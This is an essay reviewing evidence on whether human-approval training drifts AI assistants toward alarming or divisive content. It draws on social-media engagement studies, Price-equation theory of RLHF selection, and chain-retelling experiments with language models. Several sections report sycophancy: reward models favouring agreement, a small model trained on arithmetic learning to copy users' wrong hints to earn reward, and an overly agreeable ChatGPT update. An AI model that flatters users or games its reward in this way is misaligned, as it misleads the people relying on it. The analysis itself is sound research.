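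Larger studies of social media don't agree on whether negative news spreads further. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) covers 95,282 articles from four US and UK news sites, and reports that Facebook and Twitter users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative articles. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) covers 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. Negative posts received about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no significant overall difference in shares. Both studies are observational, so differences between the events reported could explain part of either result.

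One problem may be that "negative" is too broad a category. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that whether a post was about political opponents predicted sharing much better than emotional language did. If the wells story spread, it might be more because readers already disliked the official than because of the solvent.

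A Facebook reaction is the closest thing in these data to a thumbs-up, and it is also the measure on which negative posts did worst. That doesn't necessarily mean users give fewer thumbs-ups to bad news from an assistant, because a "like" under a story about a disaster can look like approval of the disaster. A user who gives an assistant a thumbs-up is rating the answer, and can do so when the answer is a clear account of something terrible.

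### What people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, come closest to comparing attention with approval directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, ranked by its predictions of what they would reply to, retweet or linger on. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then read both sets in random order and said what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

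Tweets that the algorithm picked expressed more anger than those in the chronological set, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, measured across the chronological tweets). They also expressed more anxiety (0.23 SD), sadness (0.22 SD) and hostility to political opponents (0.24 SD). Yet users wanted to see the algorithm's picks only slightly more than the chronological tweets, by 0.06 SD. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. So, at least in politics, what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted.

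Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It had less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the algorithm's timeline. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines. This looks quite like the redirection hypothesis, including the part about agreement. People who stop to think about what they want to see may ask for calmer content that also takes their side.

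That last step calls for caution because the third timeline was an exploratory analysis with only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the algorithm had already selected half of them. Milli and colleagues also point to a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues that found the opposite. When groups were defined by race or religion, ranking by stated preference showed people less content from their own group than ranking by engagement did.

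In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Rathje and colleagues (2023) asked 511 people, representative of the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, what goes viral on social media and what should. Participants thought that negative and divisive content, moral outrage and misinformation tend to go viral but should not. They thought accurate, nuanced and educational content should go viral but usually doesn't. Most participants shared these views whatever their politics. However, when people are asked what platforms ought to promote, they may answer with the public good in mind. Someone can sincerely want platforms to promote nuance and still find a nuanced summary dull, so answers about whether people want to see particular items themselves, like those Milli and colleagues collected, are better evidence about ratings.

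Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment that William Brady and colleagues ran with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky over the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. A feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. A third feed limited the influence of the most prolific and toxic users. After the election, people with that feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

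In the other experiment, less divisive content did not reliably win more approval from users. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and five other groups got alternatives that promoted, for example, posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations, but participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The main analysis pools all five alternatives, some of which replaced political posts or inserted news that people hadn't asked for, so the unfamiliar material, rather than the loss of inflammatory posts, may have caused the worse experiences.

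### Where the training signals fall

None of these studies involved an assistant, so their findings apply to an assistant's training signals only by analogy. Alarming words help some headlines win clicks, but someone who has asked an assistant for a summary will read at least the start of it anyway. Any signal the developer then collects comes mostly after the person has read the summary and knows whether it was as dramatic as it first seemed.

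A paid rater's comparison is probably the feedback least like a click, because the rater usually has instructions about what counts as good and no audience of friends to impress. The closest field measure is the question Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet. If raters behave like those users, they would favour a calm, specific summary of the wells story and might penalise one that seems to attack their own side. Boyer and Parren's experiments on threat and competence suggest that raters could still prefer the version that opens with the solvent, because it sounds better informed. Raters also have less at stake than residents, who drink the water and may care far more about reassurance or danger.

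A thumbs-up falls somewhere between a click or share and a survey answer. Like a survey answer, it comes after reading and is normally private, but it takes only a second and most people never give one. Those who do are likely to be unusually pleased, moved or relieved. The hearts on Meta's chatbot fit that description. For the wells story, answers that make users feel better would get many thumbs-ups, such as a summary that opens with the clean tap water or one that tells an angry user they are right about the official.

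Researchers disagree about what companies can infer from a user's return. The 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues cites work that treats return visits as a sign of considered preference, on the theory that people come back to what proved valuable rather than what briefly held their attention. The published version describes a workshop where experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention, which is consistent with that theory. But people also return out of habit or loneliness. Optimising for retention would favour summaries that readers later find accurate if people return mostly for value, but an assistant that is pleasant company if habit matters more.

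Session length seems closest to clicks. Twitter's own tests found that its engagement ranking kept people on the platform longer than a chronological timeline did, even though users in the audit didn't want the political tweets it selected. A developer who rewarded long sessions might get summaries that mention the brother-in-law early and leave the suspicion unresolved, because that invites another question. Even so, session length is only loosely linked to divisive content. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative rankings cut use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2, but raised use of X by 0.32. A long session with an assistant can also mean that its first few answers were wrong.

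| Signal | Nearest measure in the field data | What it would probably favour in the wells story |
|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison | Survey question about each tweet | Calm, specific detail, perhaps including the solvent |
| Thumbs-up | Facebook reaction | Clean tap water, or agreement with the user |
| Returning user | Retention | Accuracy, or pleasant company |
| Longer session | Time on the platform | The family tie, left unresolved |

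The last column is informed guesswork. The order of the rows is better supported, though the middle two could easily swap places.

### The case that the gap is small

A sceptic could accept all these studies and still expect approval training to pull assistants toward the same content as clicks. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a quick, emotional response, and Milli and colleagues describe researchers who argue that algorithms learn people's automatic biases from such responses. Paid raters may also respond quickly if their employer pays by the task. Developers also track whether people come back and how much they use the product, and can drop a model version that does badly on either measure. Attention could therefore shape an assistant even if no reward model is trained on clicks.

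The Twitter audit gives the sceptic some support. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred what the algorithm chose. Engagement clearly conflicted with stated preference only on political tweets, and most questions to an assistant have nothing to do with politics. But Milli and colleagues had also expected the algorithm's tweets to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and pleasant feelings ought to bring people back. Instead, readers felt every emotion more strongly, including anger (0.27 SD) and happiness (0.12 SD), so years of testing for retention had evidently not removed the anger.

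This is a good argument against assuming a large gap everywhere. It does less to support amplification, which requires approval to actively favour threats and bad news. In the Twitter data, ranking by stated preference reduced anger, sadness and anxiety relative to the algorithm's choices. Quick emotional responses don't always favour negative content either. Training on Meta's heart reactions, for instance, made the assistant bubblier, and OpenAI traced an excessively agreeable ChatGPT update in April 2025 partly to thumbs data. Fast signals like these can be poor guides to what people would want on reflection and still differ greatly from clicks.

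Still, findings about tweets are weak evidence about assistants' answers. People scroll past tweets they didn't ask for, by authors they may dislike. Much of what they object to is rudeness, which is absent from a polite summary that opens with the solvent.

### Data that would decide it

The most useful data would include several signals for the same answers. A developer could write two equally long and accurate summaries of each of several hundred news stories, one opening with the threat or scandal and the other with the reassuring fact, and show each user one at random. It would compare how often people tap to read the full summary, give a thumbs-up, ask another question and return within a week. A sample of users would see both versions and choose, and some would say the next day whether the summary had been worth reading. The test would need many stories because the chain experiments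 showed how little a single one can establish.

If the threatening version got more taps and better thumbs ratings, and people still preferred it the next day, the gap between attention and approval would be small and amplification would look likely. If it got more taps but did worse in thumbs ratings and comparisons, attention and approval would have diverged, as redirection requires. If it did better in taps and thumbs ratings but worse in considered comparisons, the direction of drift would depend on which signal a developer weights most, and two companies with the same raters could end up with quite different assistants.

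Outsiders haven't done this because it requires very large samples. Suppose people approve of one answer in a thousand, about the rate at which Meta's users gave hearts. A researcher would then need about 1.6 million answers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative difference between the two versions at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference as small as Upworthy's 2.3% would take roughly 30 million of each. Only a company with a very popular assistant has that many. Side-by-side comparisons need far fewer responses, since about 4,900 independent choices would be enough to detect a 52 to 48 preference. A university could run these comparisons now, but it would learn only about the signal least like a click.

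## Theory: approval training as a form of selection

If raters prefer one kind of summary to another by 52 to 48, training on their choices might change an assistant a little or a lot. Biologists face a similar problem when they know which animals leave more offspring and want to predict what the next generation will look like. In 1970 George Price published a general formula for such changes, the Price equation. Claire El Mouden and colleagues applied it to culture in 2014, and Steven Frank's *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) used it to bring many learning algorithms into one framework. Soubki and colleagues derived it for language models in post-training.

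### The Price equation for a model in training

The population consists of pairs of a prompt x and an answer a, and each pair's share of the population is the probability that the model gives it. A training step makes some answers more likely and others less so. The weight of a pair is the factor by which its probability changes:

ω(x, a) = Pr_{t+1}(x, a) / Pr_t(x, a)

A weight of 1.4 means an answer has become 40% more likely. The weights average exactly 1 over the old answers, because the probabilities add up to 1 before and after the step. The derivation assumes only that the step doesn't produce answers that previously had no chance of appearing.

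Let E_t stand for an average over the model's answers at step t, and Δs for any change in the trait score of one and the same answer. The change in the trait level T then follows in four steps:

1. By definition, ΔT = E_{t+1}[s_{t+1}] − E_t[s_t].
2. An average over the new answers is a weighted average over the old ones, so ΔT = E_t[ω · s_{t+1}] − E_t[s_t].
3. The new score is the old score plus its change, so ΔT = E_t[ω · s_t] − E_t[s_t] + E_t[ω · Δs].
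4. Because the weights average 1, the first two terms together equal the covariance of weight and trait, which leaves ΔT = Cov_t(ω, s) + E_t[ω · Δs].

The first term, selection, is a covariance. It is positive when answers with the trait tend to become more probable, and negative when they tend to become less probable. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the answers' own scores.

In the earlier example about the wells, 30 of 100 summaries opened with the solvent before training and 42 did afterwards. If all the summaries that opened with the solvent gained equally, each has a weight of 0.42/0.30, or 1.4, and the others have a weight of about 0.83. The covariance is 0.30 × 1.4 − 0.30 = 0.12, which equals the rise in the trait level.

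The transmission term is zero for any trait that a reader can judge from the prompt and the answer alone. For example, a summary that opens with the solvent does so whichever version of the model wrote it. Approval training can therefore change such a trait only by selection, which makes some texts more likely and others less likely.

This is partly true by definition. The equation takes the weights as given, so it would hold just as exactly if a developer had altered the model at random. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) calls the split into two terms "an accounting correspondence, not an independent evolution law", and Soubki and colleagues likewise present it as a way to account for changes after the fact. Predicting changes also requires a theory of where the weights come from.

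### Where transformation comes in

Transformation requires a population of texts that have descendants. Suppose models retell each of 100 summaries once. Each summary then has one descendant, its retelling, so every weight is 1 and the selection term is zero. Any change in the average comes from the transmission term.

If each round of retelling removes the threat from 20% of the alarming summaries and adds one to 5% of the calm ones, a population that starts with 30% alarming summaries would have 27.5% after one round and eventually settle at 20%. A population that starts with no alarming summaries would also reach 20%. This is a simple cultural attractor. Selection alone could not produce it, because no selection weight can raise a share that starts at zero.

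Training on text that models wrote involves both processes. A developer selects good answers from an existing model and trains a new model to imitate them, which it may do imperfectly. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company often used answers from older versions of Beam, its first model with downloadable parameters, as examples for newer ones.

How much of the change then counts as transformation depends on what is compared. A comparison of the two models' answers to the same prompts will show only selection, because each possible text has simply become more or less likely. Changes to the text itself can be seen by comparing each training example with the new model's version of it.

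### How reward sets the weights

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, supply the missing theory for penalized reward maximization, the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For each prompt, they look for the distribution of answers that maximizes the penalized reward given earlier. Their β means the reverse of what it usually does, though. The price of moving away from the base policy, π_base, is now 1/β, so β measures pressure toward high scores, and a price of 0.1 corresponds to a pressure of 10. The best distribution, π_β, has a simple form:

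π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Each answer keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Z is the average of that factor over the base answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight of an answer, compared with the base policy, is therefore exp(βr)/Z. Putting this weight into the selection term of the Price equation gives the first theorem of Shapira and colleagues, which they prove directly. For any trait g and any prompt,

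change in average g = Cov_base(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Since Z is always positive, a trait rises when it covaries positively with exp(βr) among the base policy's answers, falls when the covariance is negative, and does not change when it is zero.

Their second theorem covers weak pressure, where the change is approximately β · Cov_base(g, r). In this case, a trait that an answer either has or lacks becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it.

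Both theorems also apply to an average over many prompts, but opposite changes on different prompts can cancel out in that average. For example, training could increase threats in summaries of health stories and reduce them in summaries of political ones, leaving the overall level unchanged.

### A worked example

Suppose 30% of the base policy's summaries stress a threat, and these all score 0.5 higher than the rest. Before training, the odds of a summary that stresses a threat are 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. At a pressure of 1, training multiplies the odds by exp(0.5), or 1.65, which raises them to 0.71, a share of 41%. The table shows the share at other pressures, and also when these summaries score the same as the others or 0.5 lower.

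| Pressure β | Threat scores 0.5 higher | Same score | Threat scores 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 30% | 21% |
| 3 | 66% | 30% | 9% |
| 10 | 98% | 30% | 0.3% |

The three columns of results match what the amplification, inheritance and redirection hypotheses predict for threats. The theory establishes when drift occurs but not its direction. The direction depends on the scores, so determining it requires data on what raters and reward models prefer, which a later section covers.

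The last row is better read as a limit than a forecast, because training approaches this optimum only if it runs close to convergence and the model is flexible enough to reach it.

The effect of training also depends on a trait's share of the base policy's answers, p. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change in share is proportional to p(1 − p) and to the gap in average exp(βr) between answers with the trait and answers without it. If only 1% of base summaries stressed a threat, a pressure of 1 would raise that to 1.6%. Shapira and colleagues point out that the same holds for sycophancy. If a base policy nearly always gives the right answer, whatever the user believes, training has little agreement to amplify.

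Real training also uses a limited number of samples, so a trait can be too rare to select. If 1% of answers have the trait, a group of four answers has about a 4% chance of including at least one, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines this problem in experiments that include 210 training runs at seven levels of rarity. Reflection had this problem when it wanted Beam to decline questions the model couldn't answer. The early model rarely declined, so the company first trained it on a set of examples in which two-thirds of the answers were refusals.

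So far every answer in a group has had the same score. When scores vary, the direction of drift can depend on how much pressure the developer applies. Suppose all threatening summaries score 1, while 95% of the calm ones score 0 and the other 5% score 3. The threatening summaries have the higher average, so weak pressure favours them, and at a pressure of 1 their share rises from 30% to 37%. At a pressure of 3 it falls to 2%, because the few calm summaries that score 3 outweigh everything else. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible in general. A developer who measured only average scores, or only the first part of a training run, could therefore predict the wrong direction.

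### From raters' choices to rewards

Reward models usually learn from comparisons under an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depend only on the difference in their scores:

Pr(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

A difference of 0.5 corresponds to a preference of 62 to 38, so the first column of results in the table shows what would happen if raters chose the threatening summary in 62% of comparisons. A preference of 52 to 48 corresponds to a difference of only 0.08. That would raise the share from 30% to 32% at a pressure of 1, and to 49% at a pressure of 10. So a preference that would take thousands of survey responses to detect could still change an assistant a lot.

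Shapira and colleagues ask when raters' choices will lead a reward model to score agreement above correction. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create this difference in scores. For each such comparison, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that choice. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and there is enough data, agreeing answers will have the higher average score exactly when these log-odds average above zero.

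A type of summary can win most comparisons and still become rarer under very weak selection pressure. If nine in ten threatening summaries were accurate and beat a calm one 60% of the time, while the tenth was lurid and false and won only 1% of the time, threatening summaries would win 54% of all comparisons. But their average log-odds of winning would be slightly negative, at −0.09, because the lurid ones almost always lose. Very weak pressure would therefore make threatening summaries a little rarer. Stronger pressure would nearly eliminate the lurid ones and then favour the accurate ones, so at a pressure of 1 the overall share of threatening summaries would rise from 30% to 37%.

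Real raters may not follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a reward model trained on their choices will make errors. Shapira and colleagues also prove a more cautious result for this case. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's estimates are off by 2 percentage points on average, the theorem guarantees a higher score for agreement only when the log-odds average more than 0.22, which corresponds to a preference of about 56 to 44. Below that level, the reward may still favour agreement.

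Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Based on the second reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. They don't test this, but it matters for assistants because a thumbs-up nearly always comes from the person who asked. A paid rater who has no opinion about the town's water might be less likely to reward a summary for confirming the user's fears.

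A bias toward agreement also doesn't favour one side of an issue. It would make answers more alarming for residents who think the water is poisoned and less alarming for those who think the story is a hoax. If the two groups were about equal in size, the average level of threat in the assistant's answers might hardly change even if it became much more sycophantic.

### Tests with reward models trained on human choices

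Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or asks whether the assistant is sure of its first reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Three publicly available reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

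The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the correcting answers on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, so the reward favoured correction on most of them. The share favouring agreement was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first reply.

The team next tested whether these gaps predict the direction of drift, using best-of-N, a method in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This selection involves no training, but it can be just as powerful as training. If threatening summaries made up 30% of the answers and always outscored the calm ones, picking the best of four would produce a threatening one 76% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove an exact counterpart of their first theorem for best-of-N, in which an answer's rank by score replaces the exponential.

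As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. This is good evidence for the theory, because the team had measured the score gaps on answers from a different model. But those gaps may reflect style as well as agreement. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, and the team did not control for length or warmth.

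The team also compared a publicly available model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with the version it started from. The trained model was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This result is harder to interpret because the reward models they tested scored correction above agreement on most prompts. Agreement may have scored much higher on a few prompts, outweighing many small differences in favour of correction, or the reward used to train that model may have differed from those the team tested.

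### Traits that rise without being rewarded

A trait can covary with reward even if the reward doesn't measure it. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if selection raises or lowers it over a training run without the reward explicitly targeting it. Their toy model, described earlier, is the simplest case. It had only 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, so they could calculate every probability exactly.

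Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a user's hint, such as "My guess is B", which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The model earned a reward only for the correct answer. Every condition had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight sampled answers to each. Training did not penalize moving away from the base policy.

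The team then measured sycophancy by swapping one wrong hint for another on 512 other questions. A score of 0 means the swap has no effect, and 1 means the model always copies the hint. After training with hints that were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint. After training with less reliable hints or none, the hint had almost no effect.

Copying the hint makes sense as a strategy. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so a model that can't do the sum doubles its reward by copying a hint that is right half the time. The model could write only 16 tokens (short pieces of text), which left little room to work out the answer. Agreement was therefore an effective way to earn the reward and didn't just happen to accompany it. It still counts as hitchhiking under the definition, since the reward never checked for agreement. If the users in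 an assistant's training data are usually right, a reward for accuracy alone might teach it to agree with them when they are wrong.

Soubki and colleagues also added up the selection terms over all 100 updates and compared the total with the change they measured directly. Averaged over the three runs, the two differed by less than 0.033 in every condition. Since the Price equation is an identity, this agreement mainly confirms that about a thousand sampled answers per step are enough to estimate its terms. The more informative result is that the reliability of the hints determined whether sycophancy rose.

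A second experiment examined a model's internal activity, where the transmission term need not be zero. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Before training, they ranked the features by how strongly each correlated with correct answers to school mathematics problems. They then tracked 15 features through 20 updates: the five with the most positive correlations, the five with the most negative and five with almost none.

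Features that initially went with correct answers generally became more active, and those that went with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. The team had trained only the layers above the one they measured, which kept the transmission term at zero. In that setting, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02.

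When the team trained every layer, the same text could activate a feature more or less strongly as training went on. For the five features that had been associated with correct answers, the transmission term was on average 55.2% as large as the observed change. For the five associated with wrong answers, it was only 2.1% as large. Over the first three updates, selection raised one feature's activity by about 0.10 while transmission lowered it by about 0.15. The net change was a small fall, which hid the effect of selection.

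### Reflection's forecasts

Explaining a change afterwards is easier than forecasting it. Reflection tried to forecast changes with a version of the replicator equation, which describes how a strategy's share of a population grows when its payoff is above average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin that connects this equation to a simple learning rule with very small steps, with the probability of choosing an action taking the place of the population share.

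Beam's training sampled a group of answers to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If a behaviour appears in a share p of the answers, Reflection's equation for its log-odds L is approximately

dL/dt = 2c · g · p(1 − p)

Here g is the score advantage of answers that show the behaviour over those that don't, measured in within-group standard deviations, and c is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Reflection estimated p and g before training from a few dozen groups of scored answers. It fitted c on one completed run and reused that value for others.

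At the penalized optimum, a given difference in score multiplies a behaviour's odds by the same factor however rare the behaviour is. In Reflection's equation, the same difference initially changes the log-odds of a behaviour found in 1% of answers 21 times more slowly than those of one found in 30%. A rare tendency to gossip, even one that raters liked, might therefore hardly grow before training ended.

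Reflection tested a related equation for the reward itself on 318 post-training runs. The equation's predictions of how much each part of the reward would improve correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, explaining about 62% of the variance. A simpler method, which assumed that a model would eventually do as well as the best of several attempts it made before training, reached 0.46, or about 21% of the variance.

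The 318-run result is about gains in reward, so it doesn't show how accurately the method forecasts particular traits. On traits, Reflection reports that the behaviour equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would increase or decrease under different reward functions, and it compares forecasts with observations for individual cases. It also describes using these forecasts to change rewards and reduce habits like unnecessary formatting and heavy use of templates. A later section covers such reward corrections and monitoring during training.

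Most of the rewards in these experiments were not human approval. Soubki and colleagues rewarded correct answers. Reflection combined automatic checks, detailed criteria applied by AI judges, and a reward model that it calibrated to human judgments. Only the reward model comes close to approval training, and it covered open-ended conversation. The tests support the mechanism, which doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, but they provide little evidence about what approval favours.

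Raters' preferences can also shift as a model improves, which complicates any forecast that treats the reward as fixed. Every two weeks, the company Reflection had people rate answers to 200 to 300 prompts. With early versions of the model, their overall preference depended most on how fully an answer covered the question. As the model improved, coverage mattered less and staying focused mattered more. A trait that raters reward at first, such as mentioning every danger in a story, could lose its advantage once every answer has it.

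### Where the analogy with culture fails

Most stories can spread through a culture without changing what people say about unrelated subjects, but a model's answers all depend on the same parameters, so rewarding an answer to one prompt can change the answers to many others. Reflection trained Beam on tasks that required it to ask a simulated user for missing information, and then found that it asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. The formula for the penalized optimum leaves out this effect because it treats each prompt's answers as separately adjustable. An assistant might become more alarming about local news because raters rewarded warnings about medication, even if nobody rated a news summary.

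Culture also has no central judge, because a story spreads through the separate choices of many people, and a version that fails in one town can survive in another. An approval-trained assistant has one reward function at a time, which its developer can inspect and change. When Reflection found that its reward model gave long answers higher scores, it subtracted a penalty for length. Animal breeding, a comparison Soubki and colleagues use, is closer because a breeder, like a developer, chooses what to select for and can produce other traits as well. From 1959, Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

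The penalty for moving away from the base policy has no obvious cultural counterpart either. It stops the drift at a definite distance from that policy, even if raters would reward going further. Traditions can slow change, but nobody sets their strength as a single number or compares each new version of a story with the original.

The most important difference is that retelling can transform a story into a popular form that earlier versions lacked, whereas approval training can only favour what the model already produces. Once the assistant is in use, however, its summaries can become material for other summaries, which can transform the story again. An assistant trained to say first that the tap water is clean might therefore still contribute to an alarming story after several models have rewritten its text.

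## Experiments with language models that retell texts in chains

Researchers have used a version of the telephone game to study how language models transform text. They give a model a text and an instruction, then put its answer into a new conversation with the same instruction, and repeat. Only the answer carries information from one step to the next. Much the same happens when an assistant summarizes a news story, a reader pastes the summary into an email, and a colleague's assistant summarizes the email.

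The model doesn't change during a chain, so a story that grows more alarming as it is retold is not evidence of drift. Chains show what a finished model tends to keep, drop or add. To find out whether approval training causes these tendencies, researchers would need to run chains with the same model before and after that training, and only one team has come close to doing so.

### ChatGPT in January 2023

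Acerbi and Stubbersfield used the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They reused material from five experiments with people: Kashima's dinner party, Bebbington's flight to Australia, the paragraphs about Nancy and Denver, Blaine and Boyer's product warnings, and Berl's creation myths. The prompt asked ChatGPT to summarize the story, make it shorter and leave out information if necessary. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran five chains of three steps for each experiment. Coders then checked which pieces of the original each summary kept.

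The table shows how much more of the favoured content ChatGPT retained, averaged over the steps. A difference of 0.117, for instance, is about 12 percentage points.

| Content ChatGPT favoured | Compared with | Difference in share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that go against them | 0.058 |
| Bad events | Good events | 0.117 |
| Social information | Nonsocial information | 0.321 |
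| Warnings of danger from a product | Other statements about it | 0.523 |
| Unpleasant but harmless statements | Neutral statements | 0.070 |
| Negative, social and biologically strange content | The rest of the creation myths | 0.076 |

ChatGPT also tended to resolve ambiguous events negatively (0.183). All of these biases run in the same direction as the human ones, but their sizes are harder to compare because each row comes from different material. The largest difference was in product warnings, where the original request to advise a friend encourages warnings from a model as much as from a person.

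The participants in the 2006 experiments retold gossip and ordinary social encounters about equally well, but ChatGPT kept the gossip significantly better, which explains most of its preference for social information. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that ChatGPT may favour emotional social content, since the gossip was mostly bad news. They had also merged the four original paragraphs into a single story, so ChatGPT had to fit the gossip into the same summary as the swimming pool and the forest fires, which people in the human chains never had to do.

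The other difference is that ChatGPT favoured stereotypical details from the first step, whereas unexpected details had an early advantage in Kashima's chains. That makes sense if the early advantage came from memory, because ChatGPT could use the whole text without having to remember it.

Most of the change happened in the first summary, and the later steps largely repeated it, so one ordinary request for a summary is enough to produce the biases. The researchers ran so few chains because ChatGPT gave much the same summary each time. The small variation between chains shows only that the model summarized one particular story consistently.

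Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the biases to the training text, in line with the inheritance hypothesis. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of research on cultural evolution, takes the result as a sign that biases seen in the laboratory also exist in the wider human culture. Inheritance may well be the right explanation, but the version of ChatGPT they tested had already been through approval training, so the result fits amplification about equally well. That training could even have weakened a preference for danger that was once much stronger. The 2023 paper mentions such training only for GPT-4, as a reason later models might behave differently.

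### Estimating an attractor

Perez and colleagues ran their chains with six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and two models from Mistral. In separate chains, each model rephrased texts without changing their meaning, wrote new texts inspired by them, or continued them. For each combination of model and task, they ran five chains from each of 20 human-written texts, making 100 chains of 50 steps each. Software scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

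To estimate an attractor, the team fits a straight line that predicts a text's score at the end of a chain from its score at the start:

final = I + s × initial

The intercept I and slope s come from the data. If s is 1 and I is 0, the chains preserve the property on average. If s is 0, the starting score has no bearing on the final one. The team then supposes that another 50 retellings would follow the same line, beginning from wherever the first 50 ended. A score p that no longer changes must satisfy p = I + s × p, so

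position = I / (1 − s)

Each further chain reduces the distance to that position by a fraction 1 − s, which is the attractor's strength.

Suppose positivity runs from −1 to 1, and the fitted line has I = 0.2 and s = 0.5. The attractor then lies at 0.4 and has a strength of 0.5, so texts move closer to 0.4 with each chain. A gloomy text that starts at −0.6 would reach −0.1 after one chain, 0.15 after two and 0.275 after three. A cheerful one that starts at 0.8 would fall to 0.6, then 0.5, then 0.45.

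As a check, the team estimated the positions from only the first 10 steps and compared them with the actual texts after 50 steps. On visual inspection, the predictions matched the texts.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. The attractors for toxicity were the strongest, and toxicity quickly fell to almost nothing. Positivity hardly changed when models rephrased texts, but it rose in the two looser tasks. Attractors were generally stronger when the instruction gave the model more freedom. Of the tasks, continuing a text produced the strongest attractors, perhaps because a continuation need not repeat any of the original.

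The estimate can show a strong attractor even when the texts are not gathering anywhere, which matters for anyone who wants to use it on assistants. If a model scrambled the tone of every text at random, the starting score would not predict the final one, so the slope would be near 0 and the method would give an attractor of almost full strength. Something a little like this may have happened with both Llama models, whose texts ended up in two clusters of positivity. A straight line has only one equilibrium, which could easily lie between the clusters, where there are few texts. The attractor's estimated position and strength are therefore best read alongside the full distribution of scores.

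Perez and colleagues also found that the first step doesn't always predict later results. In one task, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic texts than Llama3-8B after the first step, but by the ninth, Llama3-8B's texts were much less toxic. With ChatGPT in 2023, nearly all the change happened immediately. The instructions probably explain much of this difference. A summary that is already short leaves the next summarizer little to remove, while a model writing new stories can keep changing them indefinitely.

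### Before and after fine-tuning

For two of the models, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B, the team ran the chains with both the base version, which has only learned to continue text, and the "Instruct" version, which the developer has trained further to act as an assistant. No other chain experiment has come as close to distinguishing leanings already in the base model from those added by the assistant training.

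The pull toward low toxicity was stronger in the Instruct versions than in the base models, but the levels of toxicity and positivity that texts drifted toward were about the same. The Instruct versions wrote shorter texts and drifted toward a higher reading difficulty, though this pull was weaker than in the base models. Perez and colleagues suggest that developers may already have filtered the training text so that base models were acceptably polite and positive from the start. They also suspect that fine-tuning strengthens a pull when people agree about what they want, as they do about toxicity, and weakens it when tastes vary.

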